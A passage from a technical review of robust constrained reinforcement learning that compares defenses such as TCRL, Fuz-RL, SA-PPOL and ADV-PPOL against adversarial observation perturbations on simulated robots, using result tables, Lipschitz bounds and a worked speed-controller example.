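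| Car-Circle | 177, 2.4 | 164, 4.8 | 126, 2.5 |
| Car-Run | 900, 0.2 | 862, 20.5 | 745, 0.0 |

The worst-case cost constraint accounts for nearly all the safety benefit. Without it, cost rises on every task, most sharply on the two Run tasks. The average cost of 27.6 on Ball-Run has a standard deviation of 53, so some episodes were far worse than others. On Car-Circle, the increase is small compared with the standard deviation of 16.

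These results make it less likely that the critic was trained on the printed minimum, but they don't rule it out, because the final constraint takes a maximum over the current action in either case, and that alone might provide some protection.

The comparison also leaves open how much of the benefit comes from using worst-case cost. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they kept an ordinary cost constraint when they removed the worst-case one. They probably did, because a policy with no cost limit would probably speed almost constantly on the Run tasks. If they didn't, the ablation shows only that some constraint is better than none. Testing TCRL with an ordinary cost critic would settle this.

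Removing the reward constraints lowers reward by 51 to 155 points and has little effect on safety. Cost falls to zero on two tasks and rises slightly on the others. The constraints therefore help reward, but probably not by hiding past rewards from the attacker, since this attacker doesn't use them. They might instead change how training balances reward against cost. On all four tasks, the full method earned more reward under this attack than without any attack, so it is hard to interpret the extra reward as resistance to an attacker that was trying to lower it.

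### Fuz-RL's weighted estimates

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, study a different uncertainty, about how the environment responds to actions. The usual robust formulation is a min-max problem that seeks the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable model of the environment. They consider this computationally demanding and too conservative. Fuz-RL instead estimates future reward and cost at several noise levels and combines the estimates with learned weights.

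The weights come from a *fuzzy measure* $m$, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every set of noise levels. Unlike a probability, the number for two levels together may be larger than the sum of their separate numbers. The *Choquet integral* turns these numbers into a weighted average. For costs in ascending order, $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(K)}$, the cautious version is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}C_{(i)}\big[m'(A_i)-m'(A_{i+1})\big],\qquad m'(A)=1-m(\text{all levels outside }A),$$

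where $A_i$ contains the levels ranked $i$ and higher, and $A_{K+1}$ is empty.

For example, suppose two noise levels have predicted costs of 2 and 10, and $m$ is 0.2 for each level alone and 1 for both together. Then $m'$ is 0.8 for the costlier level, and the estimate is $0.2\times2+0.8\times10=8.4$. The ordinary average is 6 and the worst case is 10. If $m$ were 0.5 for each level alone, the integral would equal the ordinary average.

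Wan and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to the min-max problem if the worst model is among the weightings that $m$ permits. In the example, the worst model puts all the weight on the cost of 10, but $m$ reserves at least 0.2 for the milder level, so the estimate reaches only 8.4. Any weight reserved for the milder levels keeps the estimate below the worst case, so giving every level a nonzero number prevents the condition from holding in this setting, although their appendix argues that it guarantees the condition.

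Fuz-RL uses a small network to map the state to one number per noise level. In the main text, a softmax makes these numbers sum to 1. Under Fuz-RL's equation for how the levels interact, this means they don't interact, so the fuzzy measure reduces to ordinary probabilities, apart from a tiny adjustment for numerical stability. The appendix mentions a sigmoid instead, which would allow interactions. The network also trains to match observed rewards and costs, which encourages accurate estimates more than cautious ones.

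The printed cost formula also has an error. It applies $m$ to the levels ranked $i$ and lower, which makes every weight negative except the last. For two equally weighted levels that each have a predicted cost of 10, the formula gives $10\,(0.5-1)+10\,(1-0)=5$.

Fuz-RL adds noise to the critic's input, not the policy's. At each noise level (there are typically 10), training adds Gaussian noise to the state, computes the critic's value there, and averages over five samples. This estimates the cost of actually being in a slightly different state. It doesn't estimate the cost of acting on a false reading, which can be much more dangerous. The two are related near a boundary, because a noisy state just across it raises the estimate and encourages the policy to keep a margin.

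### Fuz-RL under observation noise

Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three constrained learners, PPOL, CUP and CPPO, the last of which emphasizes the worst episodes. They tested the policies with random Gaussian noise added to their observations. The Cartpole tasks involve balancing a pole on a cart, and the Quadrotor tasks require a drone to stay within a range of heights. The table gives the proportion of constraint violations before and after adding Fuz-RL.

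| Task | PPOL | CUP | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, stabilizing | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.47 → 0.32 |
| Cartpole, tracking | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Quadrotor, stabilizing | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.47 |

Fuz-RL reduced violations relative to its base learners in nine of the twelve comparisons, left them unchanged in two and increased them in one. It raised reward in ten, and lowered it with PPOL on both Quadrotor tasks, from 164 to 161 and from 218 to 200. Many of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which for violations on the Cartpole tasks are between 0.09 and 0.16.

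The two large improvements on Quadrotor tracking are clearer, with standard deviations of about 0.05. But plain CUP had a violation rate of 0.04 on the same task, far below that of either improved learner, so switching to CUP would have reduced violations more than adding Fuz-RL did.

In a simulated power grid with noisy frequency measurements, Fuz-RL reduced PPOL's violation rate from 0.17 to 0.14 and improved its reward. None of these tests included an attacker, and Liu and colleagues' results with noise-trained policies show that robustness to random noise is little evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

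### How cautious each estimate is

The example with costs of 2 and 10 can also be used to compare the approaches. Suppose the two costs follow from two equally plausible false readings. Nakanishi and colleagues' softened worst case, rewritten for cost and without its bonus for varied actions, is

$$\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big],$$

with the same noise distribution $p$ and penalty weight $\alpha$ as in their attacker.

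| Estimate | Predicted cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 6 |
| Softened worst case, $\alpha=10$ | 6.8 |
| Choquet integral from the example above | 8.4 |
| Softened worst case, $\alpha=1$ | 9.3 |
| Exact worst case | 10 |
| Worst case over a set that is too large | more than 10, if the extra actions cost more |

Only the last two protect against every attacker in the ball, and only if the critic is accurate. The softened estimate depends on choosing $p$ and $\alpha$ sensibly, and Fuz-RL depends on noise levels that resemble the real disturbances. ADV-PPOL needs no bound on the network, but it relies on its attacker finding the dangerous readings.

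A set that is too large can greatly reduce reward. With the threefold overestimate from the two-unit network, the speed controller would have to prepare for an effective reading error of 0.6 instead of 0.2. Its highest acceptable target would fall from 1.3 to 0.9, although 1.3 is safe against every permitted attack.

Small errors also build up over an episode. If extra actions in the set add 0.05 to the predicted cost at every future step, the discounted total over 200 steps is about 4.3 with TCRL's $\gamma=0.99$, which is most of a cost limit of 5. The penalty weight would then rise in response to violations that no attacker could cause. TCRL's clean reward is below that of the undefended policies on all four tasks, which could reflect either excess caution or a necessary safety margin.

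Planning for the worst case can be more cautious than an engineer wants, even when that case is computed exactly. On a toy problem with one position and one speed, Wan and colleagues compared Fuz-RL with a min-max method that kept the system in states from which it could withstand any permitted disturbance. Those states made up only 23.6% of the allowed region. Fuz-RL used more of the region and earned 2.17 times the reward, with a safety rate of 97%. Whether the remaining 3% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a violation.

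One way to reduce a worst-case critic's unnecessary caution is to make the policy respond less sharply to its readings, which shrinks $\Omega$. Liang and colleagues penalize sharp responses in WocaR-RL, with more weight on states where a wrong action would do more damage. TCRL's objective has no such penalty.

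## What does smoothing the policy or the cost critic achieve?

A penalty on sharp responses can also be a defense by itself. Zhang and colleagues introduced one for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2020, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to constrained policies as an alternative to ADV-PPOL. SA-PPOL (SA stands for "state-adversarial") trains a policy to act almost the same way on a false reading as on the true one. This is meant to limit the harm an attacker can cause by limiting how much false readings change the robot's actions.

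### The SA-PPOL penalty

SA-PPOL minimizes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{PPOL}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big]\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network. The first term is the usual PPO-Lagrangian loss, which falls when reward rises or penalized cost falls. The second measures how much the action distribution changes when the false reading $\tilde s$ replaces the true state $s$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Training treats the action at the true state as a fixed target and pulls the action at the false reading toward it. In the original version, the maximum-action-difference (MAD) attacker chooses $\tilde s$.

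In ADV-PPOL, the robot acts on the false reading, and the resulting cost counts in the policy's training. In SA-PPOL, the robot collects its episodes on accurate readings. The attacker searches for false readings afterwards, and the robot never acts on them. This makes the search easier, because the attacker can process many stored states at once and nobody has to attack a physical robot. But the penalty weight $\lambda$ depends only on the cost under accurate readings, so training doesn't measure whether the robot would exceed its cost limit under attack.

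The speed controller shows what the penalty leaves out. Suppose the controller aims for a speed $T$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its acceleration. A false reading that is off by $\epsilon$ changes the average acceleration by $k\epsilon$, so the penalty is

$$\frac{k^2\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The SA-PPOL penalty does not depend on the target $T$, so it gives no reason to lower $T$ from 1.4 to 1.3, which is how ADV-PPOL protects this controller. The penalty falls only if $k$ shrinks or $\sigma$ grows. More noise is an unpromising defense, since SAC-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues trained to act more randomly were no harder to attack.

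### A gentler controller drifts more slowly

A smaller $k$ makes the controller respond more gently to its readings. If the car starts at 1.4 and an attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ from every reading, its speed after $t$ steps is

$$v_t=1.4+\epsilon-\epsilon\,(1-k)^t.$$

The last term shrinks to zero more slowly when $k$ is small, but the drift still ends at $1.4+\epsilon$. The table uses $\epsilon=0.2$, a speed limit of 1.5 and an episode of 200 steps. The last column gives the speed the car reaches from a standstill when nobody attacks.

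| $k$ | First step over the limit | Violations in 200 steps | Clean speed after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 199 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 187 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 132 | 1.21 |
| 0.0035 | 198 | 3 | 0.71 |

Between the first row and the second, the penalty falls a hundredfold, but this prevents only 12 of 199 violations. In the last row, the cost stays within a limit of 5 only because the episode ends before the drift has gone far, and the car is so sluggish that it reaches only half its target speed.

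Smoothing helps much more when the danger comes from a sudden jump in the policy's response than when it comes from a small error that pushes in the same direction at every step. For example, a network that brakes at a reading of 1.40 and accelerates hard at 1.39 is easy to exploit, and the smoothing penalty would discourage such a jump.

### How much cost a smooth policy can add

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds that connect smoothness to safety. They call a policy $L$-Lipschitz if

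$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big]\le L\,\|s'-s\|_p.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ ranges from 0 for identical action distributions to 1 for distributions that share no actions. An attacker can therefore shift at most $L\epsilon$ of the probability from some actions to others in one step.

If the attacker falsifies only the reading at state $s$, the expected future cost rises by at most

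$$2L\epsilon\Big(p_sC_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $C_m$ is the highest cost per step and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. If the attacker falsifies every reading and the policy meets its limit $\kappa$ on accurate ones, the bound is

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le\kappa+2L\epsilon C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

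With $\gamma=0.995$, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a maximum cost of 1 per step, and $L\epsilon=0.01$, the one-step bound is about 4, so a single false reading might use up most of a cost limit of 5. Liu and colleagues conclude from the $p_s$ term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the term has almost no effect here, since changing $p_s$ from 0 to 1 raises the bound only from 3.98 to 4.00.

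With $p_s=1$, the episode bound allows an added cost of

$$0.02\times(200+1592)\times200\approx7{,}200.$$

The largest discounted cost any policy can incur is $1/(1-\gamma)=200$, so this bound is uninformative. It becomes useful only when $L\epsilon$ is below roughly 0.001, and guaranteeing an added cost under 5 would require $L\epsilon$ of about 0.00006. By comparison, an attack on the speed controller with $k=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and noise of $\sigma=0.1$ shifts its average acceleration by a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives an $L\epsilon$ of about 0.1.

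Liu and colleagues call the bounds tight because the added cost goes to zero as $L$ or $\epsilon$ does. This shows only that the bounds are exact when the attack has no effect. The episode bound is also looser than the proof requires, because the last step replaces a factor of 2 with 4 for no apparent reason. Correcting this lowers the bound from 7,200 to about 4,000.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a better bound for reward. With reward set to minus the cost, it limits the added cost to

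$$\frac{2C_mL\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

or 800 in the example. That is still four times the possible maximum. Such bounds are loose because small changes accumulate. If an attack can change the chosen action in 1% of steps, it can change at least one action in 87% of 200-step episodes, and a general proof has to allow for one wrong action causing violations for the rest of the episode. A real robot often recovers, so a policy can be much safer than its bound. The theorems show that more smoothness lowers the guaranteed worst case, but they can't certify any policy that responds usefully to its sensors.

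### SA-PPOL under attack

The table compares undefended and SA-PPOL policies from Liu and colleagues' experiments on clean reward and on cost under the maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attackers. Each cell gives the undefended value first.

| Task | Clean reward | Cost, MC attack | Cost, MR attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 534 | 184.0 → 13.8 | 184.1 → 11.8 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 339 | 79.0 → 52.4 | 78.8 → 42.8 |
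| Ant-Run | 703 → 700 | 65.6 → 70.5 | 120.7 → 122.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 436 | 38.6 → 126.3 | 89.2 → 94.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 600 | 24.1 → 72.8 | 20.0 → 20.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 198 | 67.4 → 76.5 | 80.6 → 82.2 |

SA-PPOL keeps most of the reward, with a large drop only on Drone-Circle, but it exceeds the cost limit of 5 on every task under both attacks. It clearly helps on Car-Run and somewhat on Drone-Run. On the other four tasks, the MC attack causes more cost with SA-PPOL than without a defense.

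The increase on Car-Circle, from 39 to 126, is the largest, and may be due more to the attacker than to the policy. The MC attacker missed the undefended policy's worst readings, as the higher cost under MR shows. A smoother policy network gives the attacker's search more reliable gradients, so smoothing may have exposed a weakness that the undefended policy already had. On Drone-Circle, the smoothed policy also earned more than twice as much reward under the MC attack, 339 against 153. It may have flown longer before crashing and so had more time to commit violations.

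SA-PPOL is better at protecting reward, which is what Zhang and colleagues designed the penalty to do. Under MAD, it raised the reward from 181 to 324 on Car-Circle and from 265 to 523 on Drone-Circle. But the policies were still unsafe under MAD, with an average cost of 17.4 on Car-Circle, 23.6 on Drone-Circle and 56.9 on Drone-Run, even though MAD is the attacker in SA-PPOL's own penalty. A drone that keeps flying fast under attack earns reward but may also keep leaving the safe zone.

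### Cost-aware perturbations in the penalty

SA-PPOL may train the policy against the wrong attacker, so Liu and colleagues trained two more versions in which the MC or the MR attacker chooses the false readings for the penalty. The table gives each version's clean reward and its cost under the attacker used in its penalty.

| Task | SA-PPOL(MC): reward | SA-PPOL(MC): cost under MC | SA-PPOL(MR): reward | SA-PPOL(MR): cost under MR |
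|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 552 | 3.3 | 549 | 24.3 |
| Drone-Run | 223 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant-Run | 383 | 34.3 | 114 | 9.6 |
| Car-Circle | 439 | 91.1 | 420 | 83.9 |
| Drone-Circle | 480 | 54.7 | 336 | 52.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

SA-PPOL(MC) works well on Car-Run. Its average cost is within the limit, and its clean reward is higher than ADV-PPOL(MC)'s 506. The MR version looks much worse, but a single bad training run could explain this. Its cost is 24.3 with a standard deviation of 48.7, almost exactly what would result if four of the five policies had no violations and the fifth had a cost of about 122.

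Elsewhere, training often failed. Liu and colleagues count a policy as failed if it earns less than 30% of the undefended reward. By this measure, SA-PPOL(MR) failed on three tasks and SA-PPOL(MC) on one. Three of these four policies hardly moved, which explains their zero cost. The fourth, SA-PPOL(MR) on Ant-Run, was both slow and unsafe, with a clean cost of 6.6. SA-PPOL(MC) on Ant-Run isn't counted as a failure, but its reward has a standard deviation of 257, so some of its training runs probably failed too.

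They explain that the MR attacker searches for false states in which the policy would earn a high reward. The penalty then forces the policy to act in those states as it does in ordinary, less rewarding ones. This misdirects training and keeps the policy from exploring the rewarding states. The MC attacker can have the same effect, because unsafe states are often rewarding.

In the speed example, an MR attacker reports a true speed of 1.3 as 1.1 so that the car accelerates more. The penalty pulls the acceleration at 1.1 down toward the smaller acceleration at 1.3. It also pulls the acceleration at 0.9 down toward that at 1.1, and so on at lower speeds, until the car hardly leaves its starting point. The MAD attacker has no preferred direction, so with it the penalty pulls the acceleration at 1.1 toward the values at both 0.9 and 1.3, and the car can keep an acceleration between them.

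This explanation fits the failures, most of which involve MR. But Liu and colleagues didn't test it, for example by trying a smaller $\beta$, and their list of hyperparameters gives no value for $\beta$. A weight that works on Car-Run may have been too high on Ant-Circle. SA-PPOL(MC) also deserves more attention than these results suggest, since Fan and colleagues later found that it resisted their attack better than the other defenses, though with a large loss of reward.

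Training can also combine penalties with attacked data. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* replaces a fraction of each training batch with attacked observations and adds two penalties, one for the worst perturbation within the budget and one for small random shifts. But its attacker uses a frozen copy of an earlier policy to search for perturbations, so the attacks don't adapt as the new policy improves.

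### Setting the weight automatically

Andam and colleagues describe the weight of such a penalty as one of the most important settings in robust training. Researchers usually choose it by trying several values and then keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint and adjust the weight during training, as PPO-Lagrangian adjusts $\lambda$. One version, RaC-SA, constrains training so that an attack reduces reward by at most a chosen percentage. Since the true worst-case reduction is unknown, RaC-SA uses an upper bound based on the smoothness penalty.

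Each method was tested on three simulated robots, against 2,328 learned attackers per robot. The table shows the lowest average reward across three families of attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty, fixed weight | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Smoothness penalty, adjusted weight (RaC-SA) | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| WocaR-RL without the penalty | −89 | 596 | 185 |
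| WocaR-RL with the penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

Adjusting the weight helped a lot on Walker2d and made little difference on Hopper. The engineer still has to choose the permitted loss, and that choice matters on Walker2d, where RaC-SA earned 4,858 under one family of attackers when the permitted loss was 10% but only 1,679 when it was 50%. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues report one agent, which they selected from many settings partly for its performance under attack. The table therefore shows how good each method can be after careful tuning, but provides little information about a typical training run.

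The last two rows are relevant to worst-case critics. Andam and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward lost under attack. The bound contains WocaR-RL's objective plus the smoothness penalty. Optimizing only the objective lets the penalty term grow, which would explain why WocaR-RL performed so badly without the penalty. Adding the penalty to TCRL therefore seems worth trying, but nobody appears to have tested this combination with a cost limit.

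The constraint would be hard to apply to cost. With $\gamma=0.995$ and a maximum cost of 1, the bound multiplies the average change in the action distribution by 80,000. To guarantee an added cost of at most 5, that change would have to stay below 0.00006, and the constraint's weight would keep rising until the policy's actions no longer depended on its observations.

### Smoothing for real robots

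Another line of research smooths policies so that robots don't shake. Kobayashi's *L2C2* (2022) applies the smoothness penalty only near the current state, within a distance based on how far the state moves in one step. This lets the policy respond sharply to larger differences between states.

The method often smoothed less than expected. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three flaws:

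- The method compares the action at the current state with the action at a random nearby point, and gives closer points more weight. It measures distance by the coordinate that has shifted most. With many coordinates, at least one has nearly always shifted close to the maximum (with 33, the average is 97% of it), so almost every point gets the lowest weight.
- The original measure of difference between two action distributions can't exceed 1. Where the policy responds most sharply, the measure is already near 1, so its gradient vanishes and the penalty stops working.
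- Averaging over all states spends effort on places where the policy is already smooth. The new version gives more weight to the sharpest responses.

In tests with noisy observations on three simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms, the new penalty made motion smoother in all six cases and raised reward in five. A four-legged robot trained with the penalty used less joint torque and energy when walking, and it stayed upright under abrupt sideways commands that made it fall with the ordinary policy. But on the simulated Ant, where the aim is to run fast, a stronger penalty made motion smoother and reduced reward.

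None of these tests included an attacker or a cost limit, and the design leaves a gap when a car holds a steady speed. The speed reading then hardly changes from one step to the next, so the neighborhood shrinks to almost nothing in that coordinate, but an attacker can still shift the reading by the full $\epsilon$. The attack in the speed example begins in this situation, with the car at a steady speed just under the limit.

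### Smoothing a critic

Smoothing can also target a critic. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, tried both approaches in DDPG, an off-policy learner whose policy is trained to pick the action that the reward critic rates highest. The critic version adds the penalty

$$\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\big(Q_r(s,a)-Q_r(\tilde s,a)\big)^2,$$

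which discourages the critic from changing its estimate for the same action when the state changes slightly. On the two simulated robots that they tested, reward fell more slowly under random and adversarial errors with either version. Their adversary maximized the change in action, much like MAD.

A smoother critic doesn't always produce a smoother policy, however. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, calculate how the critic's preferred action $a^*$ changes with the state:

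$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial s}=-\big[\nabla^2_{aa}Q\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{sa}Q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Big\|\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial s}\Big\|\le\frac{M}{\mu}.$$

Here $M$ limits how fast the slope of the critic with respect to the action changes as the state changes, and $\mu$ is how sharply the critic peaks at its preferred action. A flat peak makes the preferred action easy to move. For the speed controller, a matching critic is

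$$Q(v,a)=-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\big(a-k(1.4-v)\big)^2,$$

with $M=\mu k$ and a sensitivity of exactly $k$. If smoothing halves $M$ but flattens the peak to a quarter of its sharpness, the sensitivity doubles to $2k$. Lee and colleagues therefore reduce $M$ and add a separate term that preserves the peak. Their policies were about as smooth as those trained with policy penalties. The formula requires a proper peak, though, and ordinary critics had one in only 14% to 47% of the states that the policies visited. Their method raised this to between 64% and 100%.

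*Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO with a critic that rates states rather than actions. For each next state in an episode, a gradient search finds the nearby state with the lowest predicted reward, and the policy learns from that pessimistic value. A second term penalizes the critic's slope, because steep gradients make the search far too pessimistic.

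On a simulated Ant, the slope penalty prevented a collapse at a search radius of 0.007, where the policy scored 469 without it and 6,942 with it. At a radius of 0.003, the penalty also helped when the robot's mass and friction were changed. In the worst of the most altered environments, the policy scored 4,223 with the penalty and 3,764 without it, while plain PPO scored 4,005.

Results for a simulated four-legged robot were less consistent. For a bounding gait, one penalty weight gave the highest reward under small and medium changes, but under the largest changes its reward dropped to 3.1, compared with 9.0 for plain PPO. Smoothing the critic only partly smoothed the policy. It cut the critic's sensitivity by 58% to 97% and the policy's by 7% to 28%.

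### A smoother cost critic

These studies smooth reward critics. There seems to be no published experiment that smooths a constrained policy's cost critic and then attacks the policy's observations, so arguments about the effect remain untested. Fuz-RL comes closest, but its tests included no attacker.

One argument for smoothing the cost critic is that it could give the policy a stronger MC attacker to train against in ADV-PPOL. Suppose the speed controller is at 1.4 with $k=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. The worst permitted reading takes the car to exactly 1.5, which is still legal, and with accurate readings afterwards it would return to 1.4. An exact cost critic therefore predicts zero cost for every permitted reading. With no slope to follow, the attacker leaves the reading unchanged, and the policy looks safe. A smoothed critic that starts rising before the limit would lead the attacker to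 lower the reading, and a second false reading would then take the car over the limit.

Smoothing can do harm when the critic is used to estimate whether the policy meets its cost limit, as in TCRL. The benchmark costs jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary, and smoothing blurs the jump. Suppose the true future cost is 0 up to a speed of 1.5 and 8 above it, and the smoothing penalty limits the critic's slope to 20 per unit of speed. The critic's prediction then has to rise from 0 to 8 over a speed range of at least 0.4, for example from 1.3 to 1.7. At 1.4 it predicts 2 instead of 0, which is overcautious but harmless. At 1.54 it predicts 4.8 instead of 8, so an unsafe state appears to be within the limit of 5. Training data would probably make this worse, because a policy that rarely exceeds 1.5 provides few examples above that speed. The best fit under the penalty would then be accurate below 1.5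 and too low above it.

Theory does not rule out such jumps in the true cost. *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (2021) proves that the optimal value function is smooth if the cost and the transitions are smooth and $\gamma L_p<1$, where $L_p$ measures how strongly a small change in the state or action affects the next state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 is not smooth, so it does not meet these conditions. The condition $\gamma L_p<1$ is also hard to meet, since with $\gamma=0.995$ it requires $L_p$ to be below about 1.005.

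A designer could keep the caution and avoid the underestimate by using the highest predicted cost within a small distance of each state, which is the cost version of Chen and colleagues' search. With a distance of 0.1, the critic in the example would predict 8 for every speed above 1.4. This moves the apparent boundary toward the safe side without lowering the predictions beyond it, but a car has to drive more slowly to stay clear of the boundary.

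## Do violations fall under attacks not seen in training?

A speed controller trained to a target speed of 1.3 also withstands many attacks other than the constant bias used in training. As long as no reading is more than 0.2 too low, the car's speed can approach the limit of 1.5 but never exceed it, whether the errors are random, drift slowly or jump. This protection ends when the attacker's budget grows. With $k=0.5$ and readings that are 0.4 too low, the car settles at 1.7 and breaks the limit on 199 of 200 steps. A controller with a target of 1.4 breaks it on all 200.

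An *unseen attack* differs from the training attack in its objective, budget, timing or source of information. If ADV-PPOL's policies have learned a margin like the controller's, changing the attack's objective or timing should do little harm, but increasing its budget should do a lot. The policies could instead have learned something narrower, such as how to handle the particular false readings that the training attacker produced.

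### Other objectives at the same budget

The mildest change gives the attacker a new objective but keeps the budget used in training. Liu and colleagues tested their ADV-PPOL policies against the MC and MR attacks and four simpler attacks. Each cell gives the average cost of the MC-trained policies, followed by that of the MR-trained policies. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | Random | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Minimum reward |
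|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.4, 1.1 |
| Ant-Run | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Car-Circle | 0.0, 0.0 | 4.4, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0 | not tested |
| Drone-Circle | 0.0, 0.0 | 7.6, 12.3 | 4.3, 0.4 | not tested |
| Ant-Circle | 1.4, 0.5 | 1.6, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.0, 1.4 |

Only two of the 44 averages exceed the limit, but this overstates how much the training helps, because many of these attacks don't push an undefended policy over the limit either. The better test is the 10 of 22 combinations of task and attack in which undefended policies failed. ADV-PPOL stays within the limit in nine of them with either training attacker. The clearest case is Drone-Run under MAD, where the cost falls from 48 to zero.

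The exception is Drone-Circle under MAD. A quadrotor has to keep adjusting four rotors to stay on course, so a large change of action in almost any direction may carry it out of the safe strip. Neither training attacker optimizes directly for large changes, which may be why training didn't prepare the policies for this attack. Still, an undefended drone had a cost of 42 under the same attack, so adversarial training removed most of the violations.

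The MAD results also show that the MR attacker missed some readings that would have raised reward further. On Car-Circle, policies earned more reward under MAD, which ignores reward, than under MR, which is designed to maximize it. The MC-trained policies earned 270 on accurate readings, 248 under MR and 319 under MAD, and the MR-trained policies earned 275, 281 and 318.

The mixed attackers, which maximize a weighted sum of the MC and MR scores, caused average costs below 1 on both car tasks at all three weightings. On Car-Circle, the plain MR attack caused a cost of 9.0 for the MC-trained policies, and giving a quarter of the weight to the cost critic reduced this to 0.8. Perhaps the cost critic steers the search back toward observations that these policies already handle well. Because mixing weakened the attack, these results add little to the evidence for the defense.

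The protection carries over to FOCOPS, the other on-policy learner. On Car-Circle under MAD, undefended FOCOPS policies had a cost of 19.9, while those trained against MC or MR had a cost near zero.

### Perturbations linked over time

The attackers so far choose each false reading without regard to the last one. Xu and colleagues built one whose perturbations have to develop gradually. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must obey

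$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The first formula limits how far the perturbation may move in one step. The second raises that allowance whenever the previous perturbation was nonzero, so an attack can start gently and build up. One of their examples is a laser that slowly brightens in a car's camera until the car mistakes the glare for a lane marking.

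Within these rules the attacker steers the policy toward the action with the lowest value of

$$Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a),\qquad \lambda<1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, not the penalty weight from training. The attacker tries to lower reward and raise cost, and these aims conflict whenever slowing the robot down makes it safer.

The link between perturbations over time also loosens quickly if they have to stay inside the ordinary ε-ball. With $\epsilon=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a starting allowance of 0.01, an attacker who pushes in one direction reaches the edge of the ball on the fourth step. By step 21 the allowance has passed 0.1, the ball's diameter, so from then on the attacker can jump anywhere in the ball at every step, as an ordinary attacker can.

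The table gives average costs over 10 training seeds, under the MC attack first and the time-linked attack second.

| Task | Undefended | Noise-trained | ADV-PPOL(MC) | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4, 75.4 | 65.3, 72.8 | 8.6, 25.3 | 15.6, 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6, 241.5 | 141.4, 140.4 | 4.6, 29.3 | 6.6, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6, 2.7 | 40.7, 38.4 | 2.7, 2.8 | 7.6, 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 282.0, 30.8 | 58.6, 34.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2 |

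On the two Ball tasks, ADV-PPOL(MC) far exceeds the cost limit of 5 under the time-linked attack, though it has far fewer violations than the undefended policies. It stays safe on Car-Run, where the undefended policy's cost of 30.8 shows that the attack is a real threat. Car-Circle provides almost no evidence about the defense, because the undefended policy's cost under the attack is only 2.7.

Inside the same ball, a time-linked attack is one of the attacks a true maximum-cost attacker could choose, so it can't do more damage than that attacker. If it produces a cost of 25 where the practical MC attack produces 9, the practical attack was weak, and the difference need not mean that training on unlinked perturbations leaves a policy open to linked ones. The undefended Ball-Run policy also suggests that the MC attack is weak, because the policy looks fairly robust under MC, with a cost of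 10.6, but violates its constraint almost constantly under the time-linked attack. An ADV-PPOL policy trained against such a weak attacker on this task would have learned less than it should.

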